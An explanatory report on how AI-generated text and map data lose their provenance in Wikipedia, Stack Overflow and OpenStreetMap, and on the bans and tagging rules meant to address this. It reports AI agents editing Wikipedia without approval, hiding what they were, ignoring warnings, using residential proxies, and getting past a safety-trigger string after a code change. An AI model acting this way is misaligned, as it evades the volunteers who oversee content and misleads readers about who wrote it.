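# Keeping human-verified records distinguishable from AI contributions in shared knowledge bases

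## What a human-verified record is, and how its origin gets lost

Shared knowledge bases are public databases that many people, most of them volunteers, write and correct. Readers look things up in them, and AI developers use them to train and test their systems. Since chatbots came into general use in late 2022, contributors have also been adding machine-generated text, map features and code, often under their own names and without a label. Telling these additions apart from records that a person has checked depends on provenance, which is the record of who or what made a piece of content, what source it came from, and who checked it.

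Wikipedia, the largest of these projects, is an encyclopedia that anyone can edit. It has over 61 million articles in more than 320 languages, according to *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025), a systematic review of research on programs that generate Wikipedia content. OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that volunteers draw from aerial images, GPS tracks and their own visits. Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers, where users vote on each other's answers.

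AI developers value all of these knowledge bases because the data is plentiful, well organised and largely the work of people who cared about getting it right. Google trained BERT, a language model it introduced in 2018, mostly on English Wikipedia. *Wikimedia data for AI* (2024) says developers of much larger models still often give the encyclopedia extra weight. *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*, a 2026 page from Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, says Wikipedia is in nearly every open training corpus. Stack Overflow pairs questions with answers, and its votes provide a rough ranking. Researchers can use the building outlines that mappers have drawn in OpenStreetMap as labels to train and score programs that find buildings in satellite photographs.

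### Written, verified, supported

People who praise a record as "human" may mean that a person wrote it, that a person checked it, or that it has a good source. A record can have any of these properties without the others.

Human-written content is content that a person composed. If an editor types a town's population from memory, the sentence is human-written, but nobody has checked it and it cites no source.

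Human-verified content has been checked by a person against a source or the world, whoever or whatever wrote it. If a program proposes the outline of a building and a mapper walks past and confirms that the building is there, the outline is human-verified, even though no person drew it and it may have no cited source.

A cited source supports a claim when a reader who opens the source finds the claim in it. Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires that readers be able to do this, not that anyone already has. If a program correctly copies the length of a river from a government database, the source supports the resulting sentence even though no person wrote it or looked at it. Conversely, a resident who watched the local school close may correct the date in the article while the old newspaper story in the footnote still gives the wrong one.

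A footnote alone does not show that a human has verified a passage. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes a machine-written passage in the Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The German and French publications it cited were real but off topic, and the French one dealt with a different organism. Machine-written text can also be correct. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education, an organisation that supports new Wikipedia contributors, treated origin and accuracy as separate questions. Its staff did not consider chatbot use a problem in itself, provided that the content was accurate, and then set out to learn whether it was.

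Of the three properties, verification tends to leave the least trace. Unlike writing a sentence, checking one usually produces no edit, because an editor who finds the claim on the right page of the book has no reason to change the article.

### What the platforms store

Every Wikipedia article has a page history, which, according to Wikipedia's help page on the feature, gives each edit's date and time, the editor's username or IP address, and an edit summary. The summary is a short note written by the editor, and many editors leave it blank. MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, can also attach edit tags, which label a single change and not the content itself. Some tags describe the tool used or the size of the change. KDE's *Tags*, a list from another MediaWiki wiki, includes one for edits made with a particular editing toolbar and another for edits that remove more than 90% of a page.

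Bots, programs that edit without a human decision at each step, face stricter rules. Wikipedia's bot policy requires the operator to create a separate account whose name clearly shows that it is a bot, usually by ending in "Bot". A group of experienced volunteers approves each task, normally after a supervised trial. The account then receives a bot flag, which hides its edits by default from the list of recent changes so that they don't overwhelm the people who check it. The operator remains responsible for whatever the bot does.

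OpenStreetMap groups the edits a mapper uploads together into a changeset, which records the account name, the time and a set of tags. The tags typically include a comment and the name of the editing program, and sometimes a source such as aerial imagery or a survey on foot. Stack Overflow keeps the author and revisions of each post and marks the answer that the asker accepted. It also scores each post by readers' votes, which count the same whether the voter ran the code or just liked the explanation.

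These fields identify an account and what it did. They show how the contributor came by the words, the outline or the code only if the contributor volunteers that in a summary, comment or source tag. Otherwise, composing a paragraph and pasting one leave the same kind of entry.

### When machines had their own accounts

For two decades this mattered less, because the programs that wrote for Wikipedia mostly used their own accounts. Machine-made articles are nearly as old as the encyclopedia. According to Reeves and Simperl, its first bot built articles from US census results. Most bots since then have done maintenance, and they make up to 16.5% of the edits in the English edition. Bots also wrote much of some smaller editions, including more than half of the articles in Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese.

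The best-known case is Lsjbot, a program by the Swedish editor Sverker Johansson that doesn't use a language model. It assembled up to 10,000 short articles a day about living things and places, such as rivers and mountains, and had produced 9.5 million by January 2019. About two-thirds went into the Wikipedia edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and most of the rest into the Swedish edition. By February 2020, Lsjbot had made over 24 million of the 29.5 million edits on Cebuano Wikipedia. In November 2026, that edition had about 6.1 million articles and 245 active users, or roughly 25,000 articles per active user, so people can't have checked more than a small part of it.

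However, anyone could tell where these articles came from. Each page history began with Lsjbot, so people could count the bot's share of an edition or drop its articles from a training set by filtering on one account name. Editors could also debate the bot's work as a whole and decide what to do about it. Opinion on Swedish Wikipedia turned against the bot, and it stopped creating articles there.

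The labelling of bot edits was never complete. Reeves and Simperl cite earlier work on Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of structured facts, that searched for edits recorded as human but probably made by bots, using clues such as how often an account edited and how little its edit comments varied. Reeves and Simperl also found a project that generated Hindi articles from templates and Wikidata entries, with little human input, and added them from an anonymous account. Still, a program that makes thousands of near-identical edits is recognisable even without a bot flag.

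### When people began to paste

When a person pastes a paragraph from a chatbot into a Wikipedia article, the result is a single edit, made at an ordinary pace from an ordinary account, and the rules for bots do not apply to it. Wikipedia's bot policy distinguishes bots from assisted editing, in which a tool helps but the user makes the decision, and assisted editing needs no separate account. Pasting counts as assisted editing because a person saves the edit, however little of the text they have read.

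Volunteers therefore first noticed the new material by its style. Lebleu is a founding member of WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of editors formed in 2023 to find and repair AI-generated text. Lebleu told the news site 404 Media that several of the editors had spotted unnatural prose and managed to reproduce it with ChatGPT. They then searched for typical chatbot phrases, according to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. They had to work from the wording because the page history did not record whether a chatbot had written the text.

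Reeves and Simperl found a corresponding gap in Wikipedia's rules. At the time of their review, the policies required attribution to an AI only when the process was fully automatic, with no human oversight, so text produced almost entirely by a machine could be credited to whoever submitted it. They screened 4,909 search results and kept 51 studies in which researchers built and tested a way of generating Wikipedia content. In seven of these, the researchers added the output to Wikipedia and tracked what happened to it. Reeves and Simperl propose a notice on the article's talk page (its discussion page) stating how much AI contributed and in what way. Their evidence for the gap is thin, essentially the Hindi project, and they did not examine chatbot use. They only predicted that generative AI would widen the gap, though the experience of the cleanup volunteers points the same way.

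In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors changed its rules to prohibit most use of language models for writing article text, as Stack Overflow had done for answers in December 2022. Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some of them after review, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The guideline adds no field to the page history, where a permitted AI copyedit, a prohibited paste of AI text and a sentence typed by hand look the same.

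In the same month, an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, made edits and created several articles from an account called TomWikiAssist. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers who review new pages recognised the writing as machine-made, and that a disclosure appeared on the account's user page only after they raised the matter. In a blog post described in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned*, the agent acknowledged that it had not sought bot approval and that no human had approved the changes. In this case, even the username did not stand for a person, and nothing in the page histories showed this.

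### One sentence, from chatbot to data file

An invented example shows how the losses add up. Someone asks a chatbot to expand the Wikipedia article on a small town, and the model writes "The bridge opened in 1911 and replaced a ferry", citing a page in a real book of local history. At this point, the person's chat history shows that the model wrote the sentence, and the company's logs may show it too, but Wikipedia has no record of it.

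The person pastes the sentence into the article with its citation and saves. The page history records the account name, the time and a summary such as "expanded history section". A later user can find that entry with WikiBlame, which, as 林 notes, helps trace who added a passage. The user can then look through the account's other edits or ask its owner. But unless the owner answers truthfully, the user cannot learn that a model wrote the sentence, or whether anyone opened the cited book.

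A week later a second editor changes the wording to "The bridge, which took the place of a ferry, opened in 1911". A search for the current wording now leads to the copyeditor, and the user has to go further back to find the paste. The edit may also have removed phrasing typical of a chatbot. The history shows that two accounts worked on the sentence, so it looks as if a second person checked the claim, but the copyeditor edited for style and may never have seen the source.

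Next, someone translates the article into French. Each language edition keeps its own page histories, so the French page's history starts with one entry in the translator's name. A user can trace the earlier steps from that entry only if the translator linked the English article in the edit summary.

The translation may also involve a second model. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays translators and has them use chatbots for most of the work. One of its draft translations, on the French noble family La Bourdonnaye, cited a specific page of a book for the family's origin, but Lebleu found no mention of the family on that page. A spot-check of other translations found swapped sources and new sentences with no source. So if a French reader opens the book on local history and finds no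 mention of the bridge on the cited page, the error could have come from the first chatbot, the translator or the translator's chatbot.

Finally, a developer downloads the encyclopedia as a data dump, a snapshot file of the whole database. The amount of provenance included depends on the file. Wikipedia's database download page directs most users to the current revisions, over 19 GB compressed, and warns that the complete histories expand to several terabytes. A current-revision file names only the last account to edit each article, which may have corrected a comma in another paragraph. The complete histories include every account and edit summary, but Wikimedia's *Data dumps/FAQ* notes that as of 2021 they left out the tags. By August 2026, Wikimedia had deprecated the old dump format in favour of new exports, which also combine article source with metadata.

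Many developers use a version of these files that somebody has already reduced to plain text. One such dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has four fields per article (an ID, a web address, a title and the text), with the references removed. Wikimedia Enterprise warns about this loss and offers a structured dataset that retains the references and some information about the latest editor.

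| Form of the data | Information about origin | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Live page history | Account, time, summary and tags for every edit | How the editor came by the words |
| Complete-history dump | Account, time and summary for every edit | Also the tags (as of 2021) |
| Current-revision dump | The same, for the latest edit only | Also all earlier editors |
| Structured dataset | References, exact revision, signals about the latest editor | Also all earlier editors |
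| Plain-text dataset | Article ID, title and web address | Also all accounts and references |

Developers can recover much of what the later files lack. With the web address and the snapshot date, they can check the live page history to see who added the bridge sentence. But they have no way to learn from it that a model wrote the sentence, because that was never recorded in the database.

A talk-page notice like the one Reeves and Simperl propose would record that fact, but the file that Wikipedia's database download page recommends contains no talk pages or user pages. The disclosure on TomWikiAssist's user page would therefore not have reached a developer who used that file.

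## The case for keeping machine-written text out

Stack Overflow, English Wikipedia and German Wikipedia have prohibited most pasted chatbot text. Their rules differ, but each makes the origin of a passage a reason to remove it, so even a correct passage can be banned. Supporters mainly argue that machine-written text creates work for volunteers. Some also believe that a body of text written by people is worth keeping for its own sake.

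### Cheap to write, slow to check

The argument that machine-written text takes too much work to check appeared on Stack Overflow within a week of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. According to Stack Overflow's *Policy*, the notice that sets out the site's ban, chatbot answers were often wrong but looked as if they might be good, and took almost no effort to produce. People who could not or would not check the answers posted thousands of them. Finding a mistake often took a close reading by someone who knew the subject well, and the volume had "effectively swamped our volunteer-based quality curation infrastructure".

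If reviewers have to read each machine-written answer closely to tell whether it is good, a good answer takes them as much time as a bad one. This argument for keeping such answers out therefore doesn't depend on most of them being wrong.

Wikipedia's essay on large language models treats the same imbalance as a breach of an informal social contract, under which editors put enough effort into their contributions that others need not "clean up after them". Sage Ross, a longtime editor and the chief technology officer of Wiki Education, said at a panel in September 2026 that editors used to judge newcomers by whether their prose was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. Chatbots now produce such prose for anyone, including people promoting a product or a cause, who once had to work to imitate an encyclopedia's neutral tone. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI*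 (2026) summarises the discussion.

Models have improved a great deal since 2022, as supporters of the bans mostly accept. In June 2026 Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that newer models invent less but that the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). Ross made the narrower complaint that current models can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources but usually fail to tie a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, told the same panel that he had always found some failure of this kind in student text that a detector had flagged. Wunsch was looking for failures, and only in flagged text, but Wiki Education's larger audit of student work points the same way.

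If models learned to cite reliably, the argument about work would lose much of its force, but the argument for human authorship would remain. "It's important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans," an editor known as Barkeep49 told Reporters' Lab, who also hoped that readers would come to see the advantages of such an encyclopedia. The headline of International Business Times UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the aim of the ban as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". The Wikipedian goes further, warning that if machines make more and more of the content, "humans will no longer be telling our own story".

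Taken alone, this second argument supports protecting authorship but not accuracy. It gives an editor no reason to object to a population figure that somebody typed from memory. The official reason for English Wikipedia's ban is instead that text from language models often violates its core content policies, such as verifiability. An editor who accepts only that reason should be willing to reconsider the ban if models stop violating those policies, but Barkeep49 would still have a reason to keep it.

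### Stack Overflow's ban and the moderators' strike

The moderators who happened to be on the site in the days after ChatGPT's release imposed the ban on 5 December 2022. They called it temporary because they felt they had no right to make a permanent rule by themselves. It was still in force in July 2026 and covers everything on the site except users' profiles. Users may not even ask a chatbot to reword answers they wrote themselves.

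The company that owns the site lets each sister site set its own policy on machine-generated text. On sites that allow it, contributors must cite it like any other borrowed material, because the company does not count it as their own work.

Stack Overflow's moderators sanction users who they believe have posted machine-written text, "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". Judging a post on its merits takes an expert, and there were too many posts for the experts to check, so Stack Overflow chose to deal with users rather than individual posts. Using a post's origin as a substitute for judging its quality saves work only if moderators can recognise machine-written text, and they soon came into conflict with the company over how to do so.

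In late May 2023 the company told moderators across its network to stop suspending people based on their own impressions of style or on detectors, which estimate from the content alone whether a machine produced it. It argued that these suspensions were driving away people who had written their own answers. Many moderators replied that they could no longer enforce the ban, and that the company's private instructions were stricter than its public account of them. They went on strike on 5 June. The strike ended in August, after the two sides had negotiated what kinds of evidence could justify action. They had disagreed over how many wrongful suspensions were acceptable in enforcing a ban, though neither side disputed that machine-generated answers caused harm.

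### From speedy deletion to a general ban on Wikipedia

English Wikipedia took longer to restrict machine-written text. In 2023 its editors considered a ban too harsh because chatbots saved some of them time. They also failed to agree on a proposed large language model policy, which would have allowed machine-generated text if the editor checked it by hand, including the references, and disclosed which model had produced it. Lebleu, the founding member of WikiProject AI Cleanup, who edits as Chaotic Enby, later explained that such proposals kept failing because contributors found each version either too vague or too rigid, even though they agreed that something had to change (Tech Newsday, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*, 2026).

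Removing a Wikipedia article normally takes a seven-day discussion. In August 2025 editors adopted criterion G15, which lets an administrator, a volunteer with the power to delete pages, skip that discussion for machine-generated pages that nobody has reviewed. One editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that if people can generate bogus content quickly, others must be able to delete it just as quickly.

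G15 requires evidence that nearly anyone would accept. 林 lists a chatbot's reply to its user left in the text, odd technical markup, and references that do not exist or make no sense. The nominator must first rule out innocent causes such as a typing error or a dead link, and one bad citation is not enough. The page's creator can contest the nomination on the talk page and request a review after deletion. Lebleu called the criterion a "band-aid" because less blatant cases still went through the full week of discussion.

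On 24 November 2025, Wikipedia editors adopted a guideline against using language models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). Wikipedia's AI Cleanup policies page describes the guideline as intentionally spartan. It did not cover a paragraph pasted into an existing article, and many editors regarded it as a placeholder.

In February 2026, German Wikipedia banned articles generated with language models, with almost two-thirds of voters in favor. Contributors may still use AI for translation, finding errors and research, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

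The following month, English Wikipedia's editors encountered TomWikiAssist, the AI agent described earlier, which their rules about pasting had not been written to cover. Its operator had built it with Anthropic's model Claude and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without supervision. It wrote about AI safety and forecasting, and volunteers flagged its work on 6 March. A disclosure then appeared on its user page with a promise to check the accuracy and sourcing of everything the account added, but no person had made that promise.

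One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped. ForkLog reports that Lebleu blocked the account under the rules against unregistered bots, so the block did not depend on the articles' content. Days later the agent answered a question on its talk page, and the same string no longer worked. An editor found evidence that the operator had changed the code in the meantime. The agent then posted a complaint about the editor's conduct, and the account lost access to its talk page too.

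On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had disclosed nothing, ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Some editors argued that the existing rule against bot-like editing covered such accounts. Others pointed out that an agent can edit as slowly as a person, so the usual clues of speed and volume would not expose it.

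The current guideline took effect on 20 March 2026. Lebleu, who proposed it, cited both agents and people using language models, and said that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". A few dozen people voted, and they overwhelmingly supported the proposal. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* gives the vote as 40 to 2, which Quartz repeats, while other reports give 44 to 2.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use them to copyedit their own writing, as long as the model adds no content, and to translate articles from another language edition, if they know the language well enough to confirm that the translation is correct. The copyediting exception originally allowed "refinements", but it was almost immediately narrowed to "basic copyedits", the wording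 Boing Boing quoted on 27 March. Both versions warn that a model asked to polish a sentence can change its meaning so that the cited source no longer supports it. The editor David Lovett still thought the rule was too weak.

Wikipedia's later guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content covers text already in the encyclopedia. Once editors have established that someone has a history of using AI, they can undo that person's additions without reviewing each one. The person must be blocked for AI use, be inactive, or have disclosed the use and agreed to a clean-up. Otherwise, editors must agree on a public noticeboard that removal is appropriate. The additions must also match, in timing and pattern, others that editors consider very likely machine-made. If an article is mainly that person's work, a notice goes up for five days before an administrator may delete it.

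Anyone may restore the removed text, but must first check it closely against its sources and take responsibility for it. This reverses the imbalance that Stack Overflow's moderators complained about. Removing a hundred doubtful paragraphs becomes quick, and whoever wants to keep one must do the slow work of checking it. Correct material will be lost when nobody cares enough to check it, but a person will have checked each paragraph that is restored, and the page history will show who did.

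### How the cleanup volunteers decide

WikiProject AI Cleanup has no special powers. Its members search for suspicious text, trace it and repair it, and take disputed cases to a noticeboard or an administrator. The project's manual, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, starts with searching Wikipedia for phrases that chatbots overuse, such as "stands as a testament". Volunteers usually search for several phrases at once to reduce false matches. The overused phrases change quickly as new models replace old ones, so heavy use of "delve" suggests text from 2023 or early 2024.

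The next step is to find the edit that added the text. If it dates from before 2023, a chatbot almost certainly didn't write it, and according to the guide, suspect text turns out to be this old "startlingly often". The original edit may contain stronger evidence that was later removed, such as formatting codes that chatbots use and Wikipedia does not, or a remark addressed to the chatbot's user. Later edits can help too, because in older cases several people may have corrected invented details in the same passage without realising why there were so many. Volunteers also look at what else the account has added recently.

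Volunteers then open the sources. If a reference does not exist, the volunteer removes it and the claim it was meant to support. If it exists, the volunteer checks that the article summarises it accurately. This is the slow part. One volunteer has built an AI tool to help with it, but Lebleu says the tool also makes mistakes. When most of an article fails these checks, volunteers cut it down to a few sound sentences or nominate it for deletion.

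Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing cautions against correcting only the style. Odd phrases are clues to invented or unsupported claims, and an editor who removes only the phrases makes the claims harder to find.

Volunteers can misjudge whether a page is machine-written. Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide cites research in which heavy users of language models were right about 90% of the time, while people who seldom used them did little better than chance. The guide concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one editor falsely. But the share of false accusations also depends on how common machine-written pages are. If they make up 15 of every 100 new pages, and a reader is right nine times in ten about both kinds, the reader will flag 13 or 14 of the 15 machine-written pages and 8 or 9 of the 85 that people wrote, so nearly four flags in ten will be wrong. Volunteers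 should do better than that, because they mostly examine pages that already look suspicious, where machine text is more common. The guide's figure of one false accusation in ten would hold if about half of the pages they examined were machine-written.

Detectors share this difficulty, though according to the guide the best are more than 95% accurate. It recommends using them to sort through dozens of suspected edits, but never as the only evidence against anyone. Some people's natural writing style triggers them, services that "humanize" text help others evade them, and articles edited by several people get mixed scores. A flag can also point to the wrong person. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame, told Wiki Education's panel that some flags on her students' work came from machine-written text already in the articles they were editing.

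Even a perfect detector could not show that a page qualifies for speedy deletion under G15. The criterion applies to machine-generated pages that no person has reviewed, and a score can at best show that a machine generated the page. A leftover chatbot reply or a citation to an invented book shows both machine generation and a lack of review, because anyone who had read the page or looked for the book would have noticed. Everyone in the dispute can also examine this evidence, whereas a detector's maker may not explain how it arrived at a score. Similarly, the March guideline requires more than stylistic signs before anyone punishes an editor, and recommends checking whether the text complies with the content policies.

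### How much still gets in

WikiProject AI Cleanup estimates that machines wrote about 20% of new Wikipedia articles and drafts in late 2025, and 15 to 16% in early 2026. These estimates do not cover paragraphs added to existing articles. They also do not apply to Wikipedia as a whole, most of which was written before ChatGPT.

The fall came while the rules were getting stricter, but the March guideline can't explain much of it, because it took effect only towards the end of the period. Speedy deletion and the November guideline are better candidates, since both might have discouraged people from submitting chatbot text. Speedy deletion may also have removed some pages before anyone could count them.

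The estimated share of machine-written text may also fall because the text has become harder to recognise. Page histories don't identify it, so estimates depend on detecting it from the writing itself. As newer models produce fewer of the old telltale patterns and more people disguise the output, the estimate can fall while the real share stays the same or rises. Comparison with a large Wikipedia edition that had no rules against machine-written text would help separate the effect of the rules from that of poorer detection. German Wikipedia is a poor candidate because it introduced its own ban in February.

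### Does a ban hide what it prohibits?

Critics of exclusion object that it destroys the information it is meant to protect, which is the record of what people wrote themselves. Honest contributors have a reason to label machine-generated text if a site allows it, but under a ban, adding the label means admitting to something that leads to deletion. Under English Wikipedia's presumptive removal rule, an editor who discloses AI use and agrees to a clean-up may lose months of work that nobody has examined. Editors who keep using chatbots despite a ban therefore have a strong reason to hide it, and a developer may then train on their text in the belief that people wrote it.

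The two agents of March 2026 seem to support this. Editors blocked both the one that disclosed what it was and the one that did not, so disclosure did not help the first account. Max Spero, whose company Pangram Labs sells a detector, warned at Wiki Education's panel that without proper disclosure "we could enter this culture of much greater distrust".

Defenders of the ban can answer that contributors disclosed little AI use before it. Cleanup volunteers were already relying on odd phrases to identify machine-written text in 2023, when English Wikipedia had no general prohibition. TomWikiAssist's user page had no mention of an AI agent until reviewers raised the matter. But the proposal to make disclosure compulsory on English Wikipedia failed, so nobody knows how many editors would have complied, which weakens this answer. Stack Overflow's sister sites that accept referenced machine text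 would offer a fairer test.

A ban can leave less undisclosed machine-written text than a labelling rule even if some contributors ignore it. Suppose contributors would submit 100 machine-written passages under a labelling rule and label 10 of them, leaving 90 hidden. If nobody labels anything under a ban, the ban leaves fewer hidden passages once it deters or removes more than 10 of the 100. In general, a ban leaves less hidden text if it reduces the number of passages by a larger proportion than contributors would have labelled. The cleanup project's estimate fell by between a fifth and a quarter. If the rules caused the whole fall, which is doubtful, the ban would leave less hidden text than any labelling rule that fewer than a fifth of these contributors obeyed.

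The calculation includes only hidden passages. A labelling rule would also leave ten labelled passages, which a developer could filter out and a reviewer could check first. But reviewers would still have to check them, and that work was the main reason for the ban.

Defenders can also point to ways to identify a text's origin that do not rely on the contributor's honesty. English Wikipedia has run LLM Paste Check by default since 24 September 2026. The tool looks for information that some chatbots attach to copied text. 林 reports that it recognises longer passages copied from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek. It prompts the editor to either remove the text or give a reason for keeping it. The other language editions received it on 8 October.

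The tool acts when text is pasted, which is when its origin would otherwise be lost, and someone who pasted without knowing the rule can still withdraw the text. However, it works only in Wikipedia's visual editor and only while the hidden information is intact, so it will miss people who deliberately remove that information. It will also miss agents that write directly to the site, because they don't need to paste.

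## The case for admitting machine-made data and tagging it in OpenStreetMap

OpenStreetMap lets mappers add buildings and roads that a program has traced from satellite photographs, provided they look at each one. English Wikipedia does not accept machine-written text on those terms. Supporters of OpenStreetMap's approach want the map to record which features came from a program, so that users can decide how far to trust them.

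Supporters of machine-made data start from gaps in the map. In 2020, regions with low or medium scores on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy, had 46% of the world's people. They had only 28% of the buildings and 16% of the roads in OpenStreetMap, according to Fila, Štampach and Herfort (2023), in *Global and regional level of use of buildings and roads*. Rescue teams and public health planners use the map, so leaving out a village can do harm. Programs can draw such places much faster than volunteers. "I love how fast it goes," wrote simonschaufi (2023) in *Map New Zealand buildings with the help of AI and Rapid editor*, a mapper's appeal for others to join in.

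Mappers can also usually check a building's outline faster than Wikipedia volunteers can check a sentence, because they can compare the outline with a photograph on the same screen, while a volunteer may have to find a book. Stack Overflow's complaint that machines produce material faster than people can check it therefore applies less to OpenStreetMap, as long as mappers do the comparison.

### From a satellite image to the map

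Facebook began adding machine-traced roads in Thailand in 2017, and Microsoft later did the same for buildings in North America and Africa (Frančula, 2025, *PRIMJENA UMJETNE INTELIGENCIJE U GENERIRANJU ZGRADA U OpenStreetMapu*). To trace the buildings, a neural network classifies each pixel of a satellite photograph as building or background, and a second program turns each patch of building pixels into an outline with straight edges. Microsoft's *AI Assisted Mapping* page lists 36 million outlines for Nigeria and 15 million for Kenya, made from photographs taken in 2020 and 2021.

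Most of these outlines are not in OpenStreetMap. They stay in a separate public dataset until a mapper brings them in, often with Rapid, a web editor that Meta built in 2019. Rapid shows the suggested features in magenta. The mapper selects one, clicks "Use This Feature", and can then move its corners or change its tags as with a feature drawn by hand. Only accepted suggestions are uploaded. Meta appears to have stopped maintaining Rapid in April 2026, but the editor was still online in November, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Rapid* page. A plugin for JOSM, a desktop editor, offers the same machine-made data.

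According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki, mappers should review every building before they upload it, and the outlines often get terraced houses wrong or don't line up with the on-screen photograph. One American dataset turned round buildings into squares, according to the wiki's *Microsoft Building Footprint Data* page. The outlines can also be out of date. Microsoft released its Australian outlines in October 2020 from photographs taken between 2013 and 2018, so Rapid could suggest a house that was demolished in 2019. A mapper would need a newer photograph or local knowledge to catch this.

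However, the program requires only a click to add a suggested feature, and a hidden "poweruser" setting removes the limit on how many a mapper can add. After the earthquake in Turkey and Syria in February 2023, beginners who wanted to help accepted all the machine-traced roads automatically. Experienced mappers had to repair the results, and the organisers decided to stop using AI data, according to Fila and colleagues' 2023 slides.

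### Where a mapper can record the origin

A tag in OpenStreetMap consists of a key and a value, such as building=yes. Mappers attach tags to objects, and they or their editing programs also attach tags to each changeset they upload. There are therefore four places to record that a building came from a model: the key or the value of a tag on the building, and the key or the value of a tag on the changeset.

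| Record | Attached to | Example | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's source tag | One building or road | source=microsoft/BuildingFootprints | The dataset that supplied the outline |
| Changeset's source tag | The whole upload | source=survey | Whatever the mapper gives as the source |
| Hashtag | The whole upload | #mapwithai | A tool or mapping campaign |
| Editor's name | The whole upload | Rapid | The program the mapper used |

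The editor's name is the weakest evidence that a model made the data, because people can also draw by hand in Rapid or use it to add open data from local governments. Hashtags and changeset source tags are also imprecise because they apply to a whole upload. If a mapper accepts 30 suggested buildings and draws ten more before uploading, the same tags cover all 40.

### What later edits do to the record

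Suppose a model draws four terraced houses as one block, and a mapper accepts it in Rapid. The block enters the database with Microsoft's source tag, in a changeset with the hashtag #mapwithai.

A second mapper finds that the block is two metres out of place and moves it. OpenStreetMap stores a building's outline as a "way", a list of points, and mappers explain in the forum discussion *Is it possible to preserve the edit history* that moving the points does not create a new version of the way. To find the second mapper, a user has to open the histories of the corner points. The source tag still names Microsoft, even if a person has corrected every corner. In *User:Ceyockey/source draft*, a draft page about the tag, the mapper Ceyockey observes that most people don't update it when they edit an object.

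A third mapper then splits the block into four houses. One house keeps the block's ID and history, and the other three begin as new objects at version 1 in the third mapper's changeset. The new objects inherit the block's tags, so all four houses still list Microsoft as their source, but only one has a history that leads back to the hashtag and to Rapid. More than a decade ago, the JOSM user chnav complained in *Additional info for automatically created or deleted ways* that nobody could trace such inherited tags. chnav proposed that JOSM add a note identifying the original object and its version, but the developers declined.

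Merging loses history too. If a fourth mapper joins one of the houses to an extension that somebody drew by hand, the combined object keeps the history of only one of the two. Its single source tag may name Microsoft, the extension's source, both or neither, depending on what the mapper and the editing program keep.

Someone with access to the full history can usually work out what happened, because the pieces of a split object share points with the original. For this reason, one participant in the forum discussion thought mappers fussed too much about tidy histories. But map users often have only a file of the map's current state. Geofabrik says on its *Our Download Server* page that its public files, which many people use to get the map of one country or region, leave out user names, user IDs and changeset IDs. Without the changeset ID, a user can't trace a building in the file to the hashtag,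 the editor's name or the changeset's source tag.

The file still has the object's own source tag. jhelleranta (2012) defended object tags for this reason in *Source as attribute of object or changeset?* and found them useful for judging a feature's reliability. Users who need more can look up a building on OpenStreetMap's website or log in to a second Geofabrik server that offers the full metadata, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's list of download sources. Another file contains every version of every object, with the changesets, but the wiki's *Planet History* page refers anyone interested only in current data to the ordinary file.

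Mappers used to put source tags on objects routinely, according to an older OpenStreetMap guide, but later came to prefer putting them on changesets, where a tag describes one edit and doesn't go out of date. Machine-made buildings follow the older practice and carry tags on the objects themselves, so they are easy to find in an ordinary download.

### Rules for bots and imports

The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Automated Edits code of conduct* sets strict rules for changes made "without review individually by the person controlling the edits". These include bots, scripts, imports, large find-and-replace operations and tags changed by hand without adequate review. The person responsible must describe the plan on a wiki page, discuss it with the mappers it affects, and tag each changeset mechanical=yes or bot=yes. Other mappers may quickly revert an edit that skipped these steps. According to the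 code, a bad edit is harder to undo once people have built on it.

The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Import/Guidelines* page adds requirements for importing outside datasets. Importers must have permission to use the data, write a plan that includes a way to avoid duplicates, and get the agreement of local mappers. They then post the prepared data for a review of at least 14 days. They upload it from a separate account whose name ends in "_Import", and both the account and the changesets record the source.

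Neither set of rules mentions AI, and whether they apply depends on how data enters the map, not on whether a machine produced it. According to the wiki's page on Microsoft's buildings, any import must strictly follow the guidelines, but mappers can also add the buildings manually through Rapid. Someone who uploads 500 of these buildings from a file needs a plan, local agreement and a two-week review, while someone who accepts the same 500 one at a time in Rapid needs none of these and adds no mechanical=yes tag.

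This is reasonable if the second person looks at each building. If that person clicks without looking, nobody has reviewed the buildings individually and the code of conduct ought to apply. But the uploaded buildings look the same in both cases. Wikipedia's distinction between bots and assisted editing has the same weakness, since it also depends on what a person did before saving.

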